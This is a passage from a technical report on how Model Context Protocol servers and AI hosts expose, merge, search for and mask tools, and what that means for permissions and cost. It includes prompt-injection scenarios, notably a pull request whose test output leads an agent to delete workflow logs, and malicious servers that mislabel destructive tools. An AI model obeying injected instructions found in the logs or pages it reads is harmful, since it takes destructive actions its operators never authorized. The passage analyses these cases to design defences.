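GitHub described the change as a cleanup. SamMorrowDrums explained in *refactor* (2026) that the mode had existed only on the local server and was "no longer in active use". It also complicated the program by requiring its own configuration setting, a second way of registering tools, four functions in the inventory and a set of automated tests. Anyone who still wanted the mode could stay on an older version.

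None of these reasons is about how well the mode worked, and GitHub cited no experiment in which agents using it chose worse tools or failed more tasks. The removal is therefore not evidence against letting models activate tools. Low use is also hard to interpret because the remote server, which GitHub recommends as the easiest way to connect, never offered the mode.

GitHub did not say why the remote server lacked `enable_toolset`, but the server's design would have made it awkward to support. The remote server creates a new instance for each request and registers only the tools that the request needs. `enable_toolset` changed the running instance, so its effect would have been lost by the next request unless GitHub stored the choice elsewhere. MCP has since dropped sessions, which had let servers recognize returning clients.

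The smaller default set of tools and the option to select individual tools had also made the mode less necessary, because an agent that starts with a few suitable tools has less reason to search for more. But an agent whose tasks vary widely now needs an operator to anticipate them or a host that does the searching. Other servers still offer run-time activation. The security company Zscaler, for example, documents similar meta tools for its own MCP server. When a toolset is unavailable, Zscaler's listing includes the reason, whereas GitHub's code reported every toolset as available to enable.

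### Merging tools behind a `method` parameter

GitHub also merged tools while it was shortening its lists. In October 2025 it replaced six tools for reading pull requests with one, `pull_request_read`, whose `method` parameter selects the operation. It merged tools for issues, reviews and labels the same month, then those for Actions in December and for Projects, GitHub's planning boards, in January 2026. According to GitHub, the Projects change saved around 23,000 tokens of context, or 50%. Merging saves space partly because the tools share parameters, such as the repository and its owner, which a merged schema describes only once.

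Merged schemas make calls harder to check. For example, `actions_run_trigger` can start an automated workflow or act on an existing run. The schema has to list `run_id` as optional because `run_workflow` doesn't need it, even though every other method does. A call to cancel a run without `run_id` therefore passes a check of required fields, and the tool's own code has to catch the mistake.

The larger drawback is that an operator can no longer allow or forbid each operation by its tool name, as with the combined `branch` tool described earlier. GitHub kept reading and writing separate in most cases, with pairs such as `issue_read` and `issue_write`, so read-only mode still works on whole tools. But the write tools now combine harmless and destructive operations under one name. For example, `label_write` creates, updates and deletes labels.

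Suppose a team's automated tests sometimes fail because of network trouble, and an agent restarts them. In early December 2025 the team configures its local server to offer two tools:

```text
--tools=get_job_logs,rerun_failed_jobs
```

The agent can read the log of a failed job and run the failed jobs again. The team then upgrades. GitHub has merged the tools for Actions, and `rerun_failed_jobs` no longer exists as a separate tool. To keep such configurations working, the maintainer tommaso-moro (2025) added aliases that translate the old names into new ones. As GitHub's *Tool Renaming Guide* shows, five old names now lead to the same tool:

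| Old tool name | Operation | Available to the agent before | Available after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rerun_failed_jobs` | Run the failed jobs again | yes | yes |
| `rerun_workflow_run` | Run the whole workflow again | no | yes |
| `run_workflow` | Start a workflow | no | yes |
| `cancel_workflow_run` | Stop a run | no | yes |
| `delete_workflow_run_logs` | Delete a run's logs | no | yes |

The configuration file has not changed, but the agent has gained four operations. The server does write a warning to its error log, but the warning only recommends the new name and does not mention the extra operations. Now imagine that a stranger submits a pull request whose tests print an instruction for AI assistants. The agent reads the log and makes this call:

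```json
{
  "name": "actions_run_trigger",
  "arguments": {
    "method": "delete_workflow_run_logs",
    "owner": "acme",
    "repo": "shop",
    "run_id": 4821
  }
}
```

Before the upgrade, a call to delete logs would have failed because the server didn't recognize the tool. The upgraded server deletes them if the token permits it, as a classic token with the `repo` scope does. Removing that scope would prevent the team from restarting jobs, and so would excluding `actions_run_trigger` by name.

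GitHub introduced aliases so that old configurations would not break. Without them, an agent can lose tools it needs. The report *GitLab's MCP server* describes how renamed or merged tools vanished from saved agent definitions without any error at GitLab, a competing code host. An alias works well when only the name has changed. When the new tool can do more than the old one, it would be safer for the server to refuse to start and make the operator choose. GitHub could also have limited the old name to its one method, so that `rerun_failed_jobs` allowed only restarts.

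The team can restore the old limit by checking the arguments before the host forwards a call:

```python
def may_forward(call):
    if call["name"] == "actions_run_trigger":
        method = call["input"].get("method")
        return method == "rerun_failed_jobs"
    return call["name"] == "get_job_logs"
```

The rule permits one method by name, so any method GitHub adds later stays blocked until the team allows it. The model still sees the other four methods in the schema and may waste turns trying them. A host that can only approve tools by name cannot enforce this rule. If its user chooses to always allow `actions_run_trigger` after seeing a harmless restart, later deletions go through as well.

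GitHub acknowledged the problem in April 2026. In *OSS granular PRs and issues toolsets*, the maintainer mattdholloway (2026) wrote that the `method` parameter made it "impossible to selectively enable individual operations." The proposal split the write tools for issues and pull requests into 20 smaller ones. Some are narrower than the tools that existed before the merger. For example, `update_issue` once changed any part of an issue, but there are now separate tools for its title, text, state, labels, assignees, milestone and type.

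Turning on all 20 of these tools by default would undo much of the saving in context. GitHub instead put them behind feature flags, which switch on optional parts of a program, and left them out of the standard documentation. An operator who turns on the flag for issues can expose `update_issue_labels` alone, so an agent sorting bug reports can label them but has no tool for closing or rewriting them. The tools do not cover Actions, so the team that restarts failed tests still needs its own check on `method`.

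## How the Model Context Protocol publishes tool lists

An MCP server publishes a list of tools, and the host chooses which of them to give the model. Until July 2026 a server could keep a separate list for each connected client and change that list in response to the model's calls. The specification of July 28, 2026 forbids this, so switching tools on for a single agent during a run is now largely the host's job.

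### Listing and calling tools

MCP messages use JSON-RPC, a format in which a client sends the name of a method and the server's reply repeats the request's `id`. To get the tools, the client sends:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list"}
```

A server that offers `delete_branch` might reply:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
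    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "delete_branch",
        "description": "Delete a branch from a repository.",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "repo": {"type": "string"},
            "branch": {"type": "string"}
          },
          "required": ["repo", "branch"]
        }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "private"
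  }
}
```

The last two fields control how long the client may keep the list and who may share it. These examples omit the `_meta` field, which gives the protocol version and the client's capabilities in every request under the current specification.

When the model calls the tool, the client forwards the call:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_branch",
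    "arguments": {"repo": "acme/shop", "branch": "old-checkout"}
  }
}
```

If the list changes later, the server can send a notice:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "method": "notifications/tools/list_changed"}
```

The notice that a tool list has changed doesn't identify the tools that changed, so the client has to request the list again. Clients now receive this notice only if they have opened a stream with `subscriptions/listen` and asked to be notified of tool changes.

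Some hosts have ignored the notice. *MCP*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a server whose `trigger_refresh` tool makes a second tool, `hello_world`, available. The server sent the notice, but `hello_world` stayed unavailable in Cursor until the session restarted, and the same happened in Anthropic's Claude Code. In such a host, the model could lack the schema for a tool that the server had activated and was ready to run.

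### When each session had its own list

Under the previous specification, dated November 25, 2025, a client began with an `initialize` request. The server could then issue a session ID, which the client had to send with every later request. Issuing one was the server's choice, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A server that did so could use the ID to look up a different set of active tools for each client:

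```python
active = defaultdict(lambda: {"connect_database"})

def list_tools(session_id):
    return [schemas[name] for name in sorted(active[session_id])]

def connect_database(session_id, address):
    databases[session_id] = open_connection(address)
    active[session_id] |= {"query", "list_tables"}
    send_list_changed(session_id)
```

*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, gives an example in which a new client's tool list contains only `connect_database`. After the client calls that tool, its list also includes `query` and `list_tables`, while other clients' lists stay the same.

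Alexander's main complaint was that nobody had defined how long a session lasts. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, and Claude.ai did the same until recently. Most desktop programs opened one at launch and kept it until they closed. In ChatGPT, `connect_database` would have activated `query` in a session that ended before the model could call it. In a desktop program, connecting to a database in one conversation would have activated the tools in every other conversation.

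Sessions also made tool lists hard to reuse. A client couldn't know in advance whether a server varied its list by session, so it had to fetch the list again for each session. If an agent started 20 subagents that each used the same five servers, they would need 100 list requests. Five requests are enough if lists don't depend on the session.

Another problem was that each session had only one set of stored data. Alexander gives the example of several subagents shopping for one order. They need a shared shopping cart but separate browsers, and they can't have both whether they share one session or each use their own.

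The proposal rejects optional sessions because clients would still have to fetch every list again in case a server used sessions. This argument is weaker than the one about session length, since a server could have labelled its list valid for only one session. But even with a label, a session would have meant different things in ChatGPT and in a desktop program.

### Tools that stay listed but need a handle

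The new specification removes the `initialize` exchange and the session ID, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. A server's tool list may still change over time, for example when its operator installs a new version, but it must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of another request on the same connection.

A database server now has to list `query` and `list_tables` from the start. Each takes a `connection_id`, which `connect_database` returns. If the model calls `query` without a valid ID, the server returns an error with an instruction to connect first. Alexander calls this ID a handle, a name for stored data that the model passes from one call to the next.

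The old server hid `query` until it was usable, whereas the new one shows it and refuses calls that lack a handle. Refusing these calls gives better protection because it also stops those produced by injected instructions. However, the schemas of tools the model can't use yet take up space in its context.

Having a handle doesn't prove that a caller has permission to use it, because handles appear in the conversation, and a user might paste one into a message or an agent might pass one to another agent. Alexander recommends that servers check the caller's identity along with the handle on every call. A server without logins can't check identity, so its handles should be long random strings that expire.

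One objection is that without sessions, a server has no signal that it can delete old data. Alexander replies that sessions had rarely provided a reliable signal and that an expiry time works without them. Another objection is that models might copy a handle incorrectly or lose it when the host summarizes a long conversation. Alexander replies that current models already copy file paths and other identifiers reliably, and that a summary could equally make a model forget what was in a session's cart.

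The change also breaks some existing servers. Alexander reports a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, in which a language model classified the code. In 90% of the servers, the application code never referred to the session ID, and only 2.5% used it to store application data. These figures probably understate how many servers depended on earlier calls, because local servers that communicate through standard input and output never had session IDs. Alexander describes these as the most common kind of server that keeps data between calls. GitHub's local server was one example, since it kept its enabled toolsets in the running program.

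### One server and two callers

The list may still vary with the authorization that a caller sends. Suppose a company runs one server for its code repositories. Ana's token has the scope `repo:read`, and Ben's has both `repo:read` and `repo:write`. In outline, the server works like this:

```python
REQUIRED_SCOPE = {
    "delete_branch": "repo:write",
    "merge_change": "repo:write",
    "read_file": "repo:read",
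}

def list_tools(token):
    scopes = verified_scopes(token)
    return [schemas[name] for name in sorted(REQUIRED_SCOPE)
            if REQUIRED_SCOPE[name] in scopes]

def call_tool(token, name, arguments):
    if REQUIRED_SCOPE.get(name) not in verified_scopes(token):
        return error(-32602, "Unknown tool: " + name)
    return functions[name](**arguments)
```

Ana's agent receives `read_file`, and Ben's receives all three tools. Ana gets the same list from a laptop and a phone, even while Ben's agent is using the server. If an injected instruction makes Ana's agent call `delete_branch`, the server rejects the call because `call_tool` checks the token again.

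Under Alexander's proposal, a call can no longer change the tool list as a side effect. Alexander doesn't discuss where activation should happen instead, but the rules leave two main ways to activate a listed tool for one agent during a run: the host can activate it, or the agent's credentials can change. An operator can still change the server's tools, but this affects every caller with the same permissions.

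The Model Context Protocol's *Client Best Practices* recommends that hosts fetch the whole tool list as usual, but keep most of the schemas out of the model's context and give the model a search tool for finding them. The server would still run a tool hidden from the model, so the host must check each call before forwarding it. A host can also wait to connect to a server until a task needs it.

In Ana's case, activation through credentials would start with the user approving `repo:write`. The host would then obtain a new token, and the next `tools/list` request would return all three tools. Because the user has to approve the scope, text that Ana's agent reads can't activate the tools on its own. But the agent may never ask for the scope if it can't see the tools that need it. GitHub's remote server avoids this problem for OAuth logins by listing the tools even when the token lacks the scope.

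A server can also keep its published list fixed and put a second catalog behind it. MuleSoft's *MCP Tools Progressive Disclosure Policy* describes a gateway, a program between clients and servers, that replaces the list with `search_tools` and `invoke_tool`. The model searches for a tool, then runs it by passing its name to `invoke_tool`. MuleSoft documents this for older versions of MCP, but the design seems compatible with the new rule because the published list never changes. The gateway or the host still has to inspect the arguments to tell a harmless call from a deletion, as with GitHub's merged tools.

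### How long a client can keep a list

Servers should return tools in the same order each time unless the set has changed. This lets a host send the model an identical block of schemas and reuse its prompt cache.

The `ttlMs` field gives the number of milliseconds for which a client can treat the list as fresh. Model Context Protocol's *TTL for List Results* points out that, with notices alone, a client could not tell a list that changed daily from one that changed every second. The new field is a hint, and the server may change its tools before the time is up.

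Suppose two clients fetch a tool list at 12:00, and its `ttlMs` is 300000 (five minutes). One has subscribed to notices and the other hasn't. At 12:02 the operator withdraws `delete_branch`.

| Time | Client with notices | Client without notices |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Stores the list | Stores the list |
| 12:02 | Receives a notice and treats its copy as out of date | Keeps the old list |
| 12:03 | Has fetched the new list, without `delete_branch` | Forwards the model's call to `delete_branch`; the server rejects it |
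| 12:05 | Still has a fresh list | Fetches a new list the next time it needs one |

According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), the error at 12:03 is a good reason for a client to fetch the list early, but the specification doesn't require it to. If a later fetch fails, for example because the server is down, the client may keep using the old list.

The old list is harmless if the server no longer runs the tool. If the operator removed `delete_branch` from the list but left it in the dispatcher, the call at 12:03 still deletes a branch. Setting `ttlMs` to zero shortens the delay but doesn't fix this, because the tool's name can also remain in the conversation. An operator withdrawing a dangerous tool should therefore block calls to it before updating the list.

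The `cacheScope` field controls who can receive a cached tool list. A client or gateway may give a `public` list to any user, but it may reuse a `private` list only for requests with the same authorization. When a user gets a new token, the client has to fetch the private list again.

Suppose the company's server marks Ben's list `public` by mistake and lets clients keep it for an hour. A gateway stores the list and gives it to Ana's agent, which then sees `delete_branch` and `merge_change` and may waste turns calling them. If the tool descriptions contain confidential details, such as the name of an unannounced product, her agent receives those too. If Ana's list reaches the gateway first instead, Ben's agent loses its write tools for up to an hour.

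In either case, the check in `call_tool` still protects the branches. Without it, Ana's agent could delete one if the server carried out the deletion with its own powerful token. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires servers to control access to each tool separately and forbids them to rely on `cacheScope` alone. *MCP in production* (Kearns, 2026) lists caching a user's data with a shareable scope as a common mistake. The official development kits for PHP and Python default to `private` with a caching time of zero, so developers have to turn on sharing deliberately.

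### Calls to tools outside the list

A caller can request a tool that isn't on its list because it has an old copy of the list, follows an injected instruction or guesses the name. The Model Context Protocol treats a call to an unknown tool as a protocol error, with the code -32602 in its example. Its rules for tools don't require a server to refuse calls to every tool it left off the caller's list. A server could filter the list only to save context and still run the omitted tools for callers with permission, much as AgentScope 1.x ran tools in inactive groups. Operators who want the list to restrict which tools a caller can use have to enforce it on calls too.

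The protocol's release candidate requires HTTP requests to carry the method and the tool's name in headers, and servers must reject a request whose headers and body disagree (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway can therefore block `delete_branch` by reading the `Mcp-Name` header. A server can also specify arguments for clients to copy into headers. If GitHub did this for the `method` argument of `actions_run_trigger`, a gateway could allow restarts and block log deletion without reading the body.

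### How far a client can trust annotations

Besides `readOnlyHint`, which GitHub uses for its read-only mode, a tool can have three other hints about its behavior. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives their defaults in an article on annotations:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | Possible use by a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the approval request |
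| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite something | true | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | true | Check the output for untrusted text |

The defaults assume the worst, so a host that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as dangerous. Some hosts apply them less strictly.

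A server's hints aren't guaranteed to be true. A malicious server could label `delete_branch` read-only, and a host that relied on the label would run the tool without asking the user. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original debate, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers.

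Hosmer's rule is stricter than it needs to be. If an untrusted server labels a tool destructive, a host can safely show a warning, since a false label would only cause an unnecessary prompt. Trust matters when a hint would make the host relax its checks, as `readOnlyHint` does. But the specification lets each client decide which servers to trust, and most trust any server the user has installed. A server can also change a tool after the user has approved it.

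Each hint describes a single tool, so even accurate hints don't show the risk of combining tools. A tool that searches email is riskier when the agent can also send messages to strangers, because an injected instruction could make the agent search the email and send out what it finds. A host could use `openWorldHint` to detect such combinations and require approval before anything leaves the company. For a firm guarantee, the Model Context Protocol project recommends network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code.

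Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open in March 2026, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitive data. None of them was on the Model Context Protocol's list of accepted and final proposals in late November.

### Proposals for groups and tags

MCP's tool list is flat. A server can put related tools next to each other or give their names a common prefix, but the protocol has no standard field for a group. Some toolkits add their own. The MCP toolkit for Nuxt, a web framework, stores groups and tags in each tool's `_meta` field. According to its documentation, these will map to SEP-1300, a proposed change to MCP. A host that doesn't support Nuxt's fields will ignore them.

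The late-November list of accepted and final proposals contains none for groups or tags. An interest group had been studying the subject under Model Context Protocol's *Primitive Grouping Charter*, and by November it had become the Progressive Disclosure Working Group. Its charter lists its status as "Active Exploration". The members are comparing groups with tool search and with letting the model write code that calls tools. They can recommend changes but not approve them. The charter excludes organizing tools by client privilege level, so any groups that result will probably help with context, while other parts of the system handle permissions.

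The project also plans an experimental way for clients to discover a server's tools as they need them, according to its roadmap, updated on November 16 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The next specification is due on March 30, 2027 (Model Context Protocol, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026), but the roadmap doesn't commit the project to including this feature. The designers will have to decide how much of the catalog a client can still fetch at once. If a server reveals tools only through its own search, a host with a better search method can't use it on tools it hasn't received.

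## Tool search in Claude and masking in Manus

A host connected to several MCP servers may receive hundreds of tools, far more than it should show the model at once. Two methods let it keep the whole catalog without rewriting the tool list during a run. Tool search, which Anthropic released in November 2025, keeps most schemas out of the model's context until the model searches for them. Masking, which the agent company Manus described in July 2025, puts every schema in the context but prevents the model from generating the names of tools not allowed at that step.

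Tool search and masking change which tool calls the model is likely or able to generate. They leave the dispatcher unchanged, so it will still run a call to a hidden or masked tool unless the developer adds a check.

### One request with tool search

Keeping a schema out of the context until a search finds it is known as deferred loading. Suppose an agent for `acme/shop` has 60 tools. It needs `read_file` all the time and `delete_branch` only rarely. The developer adds a search tool to the list and marks the rarely used tools with `defer_loading`:

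```json
[
  {
    "type": "tool_search_tool_bm25_20251119",
    "name": "tool_search_tool_bm25"
  },
  {
    "name": "read_file",
    "description": "Read a file from a repository.",
    "input_schema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "repo": {"type": "string"},
        "path": {"type": "string"}
      },
      "required": ["repo", "path"]
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "delete_branch",
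    "description": "Delete a branch from a repository.",
    "input_schema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "repo": {"type": "string"},
        "branch": {"type": "string"}
      },
      "required": ["repo", "branch"]
    },
    "defer_loading": true
  }
]
```

The other 58 definitions follow in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the developer still sends every definition with every request, because Anthropic's servers need them to run the search. The setting controls only what reaches the model. Here the model starts with the search tool and `read_file`, and doesn't even see the name of `delete_branch`.

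When a user asks the agent to remove the old checkout branch, the model searches for a suitable tool and then calls it. Both steps come back to the developer in one response, whose main parts are:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "server_tool_use",
    "id": "srvtoolu_01",
    "name": "tool_search_tool_bm25",
    "input": {"query": "delete a branch"}
  },
  {
    "type": "tool_search_tool_result",
    "tool_use_id": "srvtoolu_01",
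    "content": {
      "type": "tool_search_tool_search_result",
      "tool_references": [
        {"type": "tool_reference", "tool_name": "delete_branch"},
        {"type": "tool_reference", "tool_name": "list_branches"}
      ]
    }
  },
  {
    "type": "tool_use",
    "id": "toolu_02",
    "name": "delete_branch",
    "input": {"repo": "acme/shop", "branch": "old-checkout"}
  }
]
```

The search result contains only tool names. Before the model continues, Anthropic's servers expand each name into the tool's full schema at that point in the conversation. This gives the model the tool's parameters, such as the repository and branch for `delete_branch`. The developer's program then runs the function as it would for any other tool.

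The next request contains the same definitions and the whole history, including the search result. The servers expand the references again, so the model can call `delete_branch` later without another search.

Anthropic offers two kinds of tool search. One accepts ordinary language and ranks tools with BM25, a standard formula that scores texts by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words. The other takes a regular expression, a pattern such as `(delete|remove).*branch`. Both search the names and descriptions of tools and their arguments, and return up to five tools unless the model asks for more. A request can include up to 10,000 deferred tools.

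Either search can miss a tool whose author used different words from the query. If the branch tool were called `prune_ref` and its description never mentioned branches, the search above might return nothing. Anthropic's servers treat that as an empty result, not an error, so the model might tell the user that it can't delete branches. Developers can put likely search words in the descriptions, though an attacker can do the same to push a tool up the results. Developers can also give related tools a prefix such as `github_` so that one query finds them all, or supply their own search, such as one that compares texts by meaning.

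### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, gave the example of an agent connected to five MCP servers. Tokens here are the fragments of text that providers use to measure input.

| Server | Tools | Tokens of definitions |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 35 | about 26,000 |
| Slack | 11 | about 21,000 |
| Sentry | 5 | about 3,000 |
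| Grafana | 5 | about 3,000 |
| Splunk | 2 | about 2,000 |
| Total | 58 | about 55,000 |

Slack's tools average about 1,900 tokens each and GitHub's about 740, so the number of tools is a poor predictor of how many tokens they take up.

Anthropic's claimed 85% reduction in tokens comes from a slightly larger setup, with about 72,000 tokens of tool definitions. Without search, the context held about 77,000 tokens before any work began. With search, it held about 8,700, including 500 for the search tool and 3,000 for the three to five tools it loaded. That is a reduction of 89%, slightly more than the article's figure. The current guide gives the typical reduction as over 85%. An agent that needs 30 of its 58 tools in one session would save far fewer tokens.

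Anthropic also reported that search improved accuracy on tests with large tool libraries:

| Model | All tools loaded | With tool search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 49% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.5% | 88.1% |

These results come from Anthropic's internal tests. The article doesn't give the number of tasks, the number of tools or the standard for success, so independent tests of tool retrieval are more useful evidence. The results are also a year old, and Anthropic has since deprecated Opus 4.5 on its platform. Search added 25 percentage points for the older model but only 8.6 for the newer one. The benefit may have shrunk further since then, although Anthropic warns in its current guide that Claude chooses less accurately with more than 30 to 50 tools available.

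Opus 4 still failed 26% of the tests. Nous Research's *Tool Search*, the guide to a similar feature in an agent called Hermes, attributes these failures to retrieval, but the figures don't support this because a model can also find the right tool and fill in its arguments incorrectly. Anthropic lists incorrect arguments among the most common failures.

### Tool search as the default

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now uses tool search by default. It defers MCP tools and some built-in ones, but always loads core tools such as Bash, which runs shell commands. The default has exceptions, including older models, some deployments on Microsoft's cloud and sessions configured for US health-privacy rules. A user can set `ENABLE_TOOL_SEARCH=auto:5` to load all tools at the start unless the definitions of deferrable tools reach 5% of the context window.

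Discovered tools don't always stay loaded. When Claude Code replaces old messages with a summary to save space, it also drops the schemas that searches added to those messages. The model then has to search again, as Anthropic explains in its guide for developers who build on Claude Code.

With Anthropic's basic interface, the model has no information about a deferred tool unless the developer mentions it, but Claude Code loads the names of deferred tools when a session starts. In Nous Research's own benchmarks, models without such a list ran GitHub's command-line program in the terminal instead of searching for the deferred GitHub tools, or reported that the agent lacked the capability. Once Hermes listed the deferred tools by name, with short descriptions where they fit, agents completed as many tasks as they did with all schemas loaded.

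OpenAI's equivalent feature works with GPT-5.4 and later models. According to OpenAI's *Tool search*, the model always sees the name and description of an individual deferred function, so deferring it saves little more than the tokens in its parameter schema. Developers save more by grouping functions in a namespace, such as `crm` for customer records. The model then sees only the namespace's name and description until it loads the functions it needs. OpenAI recommends fewer than 10 functions per namespace and says it trained its models to search mainly namespaces and MCP servers.

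OpenAI can run the search itself or leave it to the developer's application. If the application runs the search, it can return tools that were not in the original request. For example, it could look up the user's role and return `delete_branch` only if the user is a maintainer. Anthropic also accepts results from a developer's own search, but the request must include a definition for every tool in those results.

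OpenAI's Agents API automatically defers MCP tools on models that support it. Vaughan (2026) reports in *MCP Tool Search by Default* that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, made tool search the default in June 2026 for servers that advertise the capability. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, also turns tool search on by default, according to GitHub's *Tool search*.

### Masking in Manus

Manus sells a general-purpose agent that browses the web, runs commands and writes files. The company tried loading tools on demand and decided against it. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, gives two reasons to avoid adding or removing tools during a run. Changing the list invalidates the prompt cache, and a model gets confused when earlier calls refer to tools that are no longer defined. Ji mentions experiments behind this advice but publishes no measurements.

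Manus therefore left every schema in place and restricted the model's output. A model generates text one token at a time. For each possible next token `i` it computes a score `z(i)`, called a logit, and the software that runs the model converts the scores into probabilities:

```text
p(i) = exp(z(i)) / (sum of exp(z(j)) over all tokens j)
```

Masking sets the score of each forbidden token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero, and the other probabilities rise proportionally so that they still sum to 100%. Suppose that, at the start of a tool name, the model gives `shell_` a probability of 60%, `browser_` 30% and `file_` 10%. If the program masks `shell_`, `browser_` rises to 75% and `file_` to 25%. An injected instruction to run a shell command can't make the model choose `shell_`, because no text in the context can raise a masked token's probability above zero.

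A tool name usually spans several tokens, so a mask for arbitrary names has to track how much of the name the model has produced. Manus avoided this by giving related tools the same prefix, such as `browser_` for web tools and `shell_` for command-line tools. The program can write the start of the model's reply, a technique called prefilling, and stop after `{"name": "browser_`. The model has to continue from there, so it can complete the name of any browser tool but not a shell tool.

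The program can also prefill less of the reply. If it stops after the marker that opens a tool call, the model must call a tool but can choose which one. If it writes only the marker that opens the reply, the model can call a tool or answer in words.

A prefix doesn't guarantee that a tool belongs to the group. A user might connect an MCP server with a tool called `browser_export` that uploads files, and the prefill would allow it along with Manus's own browser tools. A host that relies on prefixes should rename external tools.

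To decide which tools to allow, Manus uses a state machine, a program that is always in one of several defined states and moves between them by fixed rules. In Ji's example, a new message from the user puts the agent in a state where it has to reply before it acts. A fuller version might look like this:

```python
ALLOWED_PREFIXES = {
    "new_message": [],
    "researching": ["browser_"],
    "building": ["shell_", "file_"],
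}
```

Here the program chooses the state, whereas AgentScope's meta tool lets the model choose its own tool groups. So instructions in a malicious web page can't simply get the model to activate the shell tools while the agent is researching. But, as with AgentScope's groups, the page's text may still influence the model once the agent starts building. And if the state depends on something the model writes, such as a plan, the page might influence the state too.

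Masking has two drawbacks that tool search largely avoids. First, all the schemas stay in the context, and 55,000 tokens of them would fill more than a quarter of a 200,000-token window. Second, the state machine can restrict the model to the wrong tools for the task. In the example above, a shell tool was the model's most likely choice, but the mask forced it to choose something else. If the program has prefilled the start of a browser tool's name, the model has to call a browser tool.

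Few developers who rent a model through an API can edit its logits directly, but OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting has a similar effect. The developer names the permitted tools separately from the full list:

```json
{
  "tool_choice": {
    "type": "allowed_tools",
    "mode": "auto",
    "tools": [
      {"type": "function", "name": "read_file"},
      {"type": "function", "name": "list_branches"}
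    ]
  }
}
```

`delete_branch` stays in the model's list, but the model can't call it in this turn. With tool search, OpenAI applies the setting only to tools that are already callable, so it is most useful for narrowing the set of tools the model has loaded.

Ji's post describes Manus as it was in mid-2025. Schmid (2025) reports in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* that by December the company had changed its agent's design, including how it managed tools.

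### What it costs to change the tool list

Ji's first objection to changing the list is about money and speed. A Manus task takes about 50 tool calls on average, and the model reads about 100 tokens for each one it writes, so most of what it processes is context it has already read. The prompt cache makes this rereading cheaper. On most Claude models, a token read from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

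Take the block of tool schemas alone, over 30 turns, and count its cost in full-price reads. If the list never changes, the first turn costs one full read and each of the other 29 costs a tenth:

```text
1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9
```

If the list changes every five turns, the agent uses six lists. It reads each of them once at full price and four times from the cache:

```text
6 × (1 + 4 × 0.1) = 8.4
```

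For 55,000 tokens of schemas, the fixed list costs as much as 214,500 full-price tokens and the changing list as much as 462,000. At the $3 per million tokens that Ji gives for Claude Sonnet, that is about $0.64 compared with $1.39. These figures assume that all the lists are equally long and that each change comes at the start of the block, and they exclude any surcharge for writing to the cache.

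In practice, a changing list is usually shorter, since the reason to change it is to save space. Counting only the schemas, it is cheaper than the fixed list if its average length is below 46% of the full list (3.9 divided by 8.4). But the agent also loses the cache for everything after the schemas, because the stored computation for each token depends on all the tokens before it. Even an unchanged sentence from turn 3 must be recomputed if a schema before it changes. On Claude, the agent loses the cache for the system prompt and all the messages, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching*.

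Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. The list changes before turns 6, 11, 16, 21 and 26, when the history is 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 tokens long. The agent has to read those 150,000 tokens at full price instead of a tenth, which adds the equivalent of 135,000 full-price tokens. In this example, that is enough to cancel the saving from a list only a fifth as long:

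| Method | Schemas | Extra cost of rereading history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 55,000 tokens of schemas, never changed | 214,500 | 0 | 214,500 |
| 11,000 tokens, changed every five turns | 92,400 | 135,000 | 227,400 |
| Tool search, 3,500 tokens in all | 13,650 | 0 | 13,650 |

The last row is based on Anthropic's launch figures for the search tool and the schemas it loads, with all the schemas loaded on the first turn. Loading some of them later would lower the total. The row doesn't include the extra step that each search takes.

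Tool search keeps the cache because it never changes the start of the prompt. The servers add each discovered schema at the point in the conversation where the search happened, and on later turns the model reads it from the cache like any other message. OpenAI's version also adds new tools at the end of the context. Keeping the cache answers Ji's first objection to loading tools on demand. Tool search mostly answers the second too, because the agent only adds tools, at least until a summary replaces the messages that contain them.

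On Claude, restricting calls by changing the `tool_choice` setting between turns also invalidates the cached messages, though it keeps the cached tools and system prompt. Anthropic has a beta feature that avoids this and lets developers actually deactivate tools during a run without changing the tool list. The developer declares every tool at the start, then adds `tool_addition` and `tool_removal` blocks to the conversation to offer or withdraw a tool from that point on.

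The cheaper cached reads are, the more a changing list costs relative to a fixed one. On Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, cached reads cost a fortieth of the normal input price. Over 30 turns, the fixed list costs as much as 1.725 full-price reads and the changing list as much as 6.6, so the changing list costs almost four times as much, up from about twice.

Changing the tool list can also cause an error on that model. Claude's responses may include thinking blocks, records of its reasoning that the program sends back with the history. For accounts created since August 31, 2026, the API rejects a request that returns one of these blocks if anything earlier in the context, including the tools, has changed. The developer can have the API drop the affected blocks instead, but then the model loses that reasoning. A toolkit that rebuilds its tool list whenever a group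 is activated, as AgentScope does, would have to handle this.

### When a call reaches the dispatcher anyway

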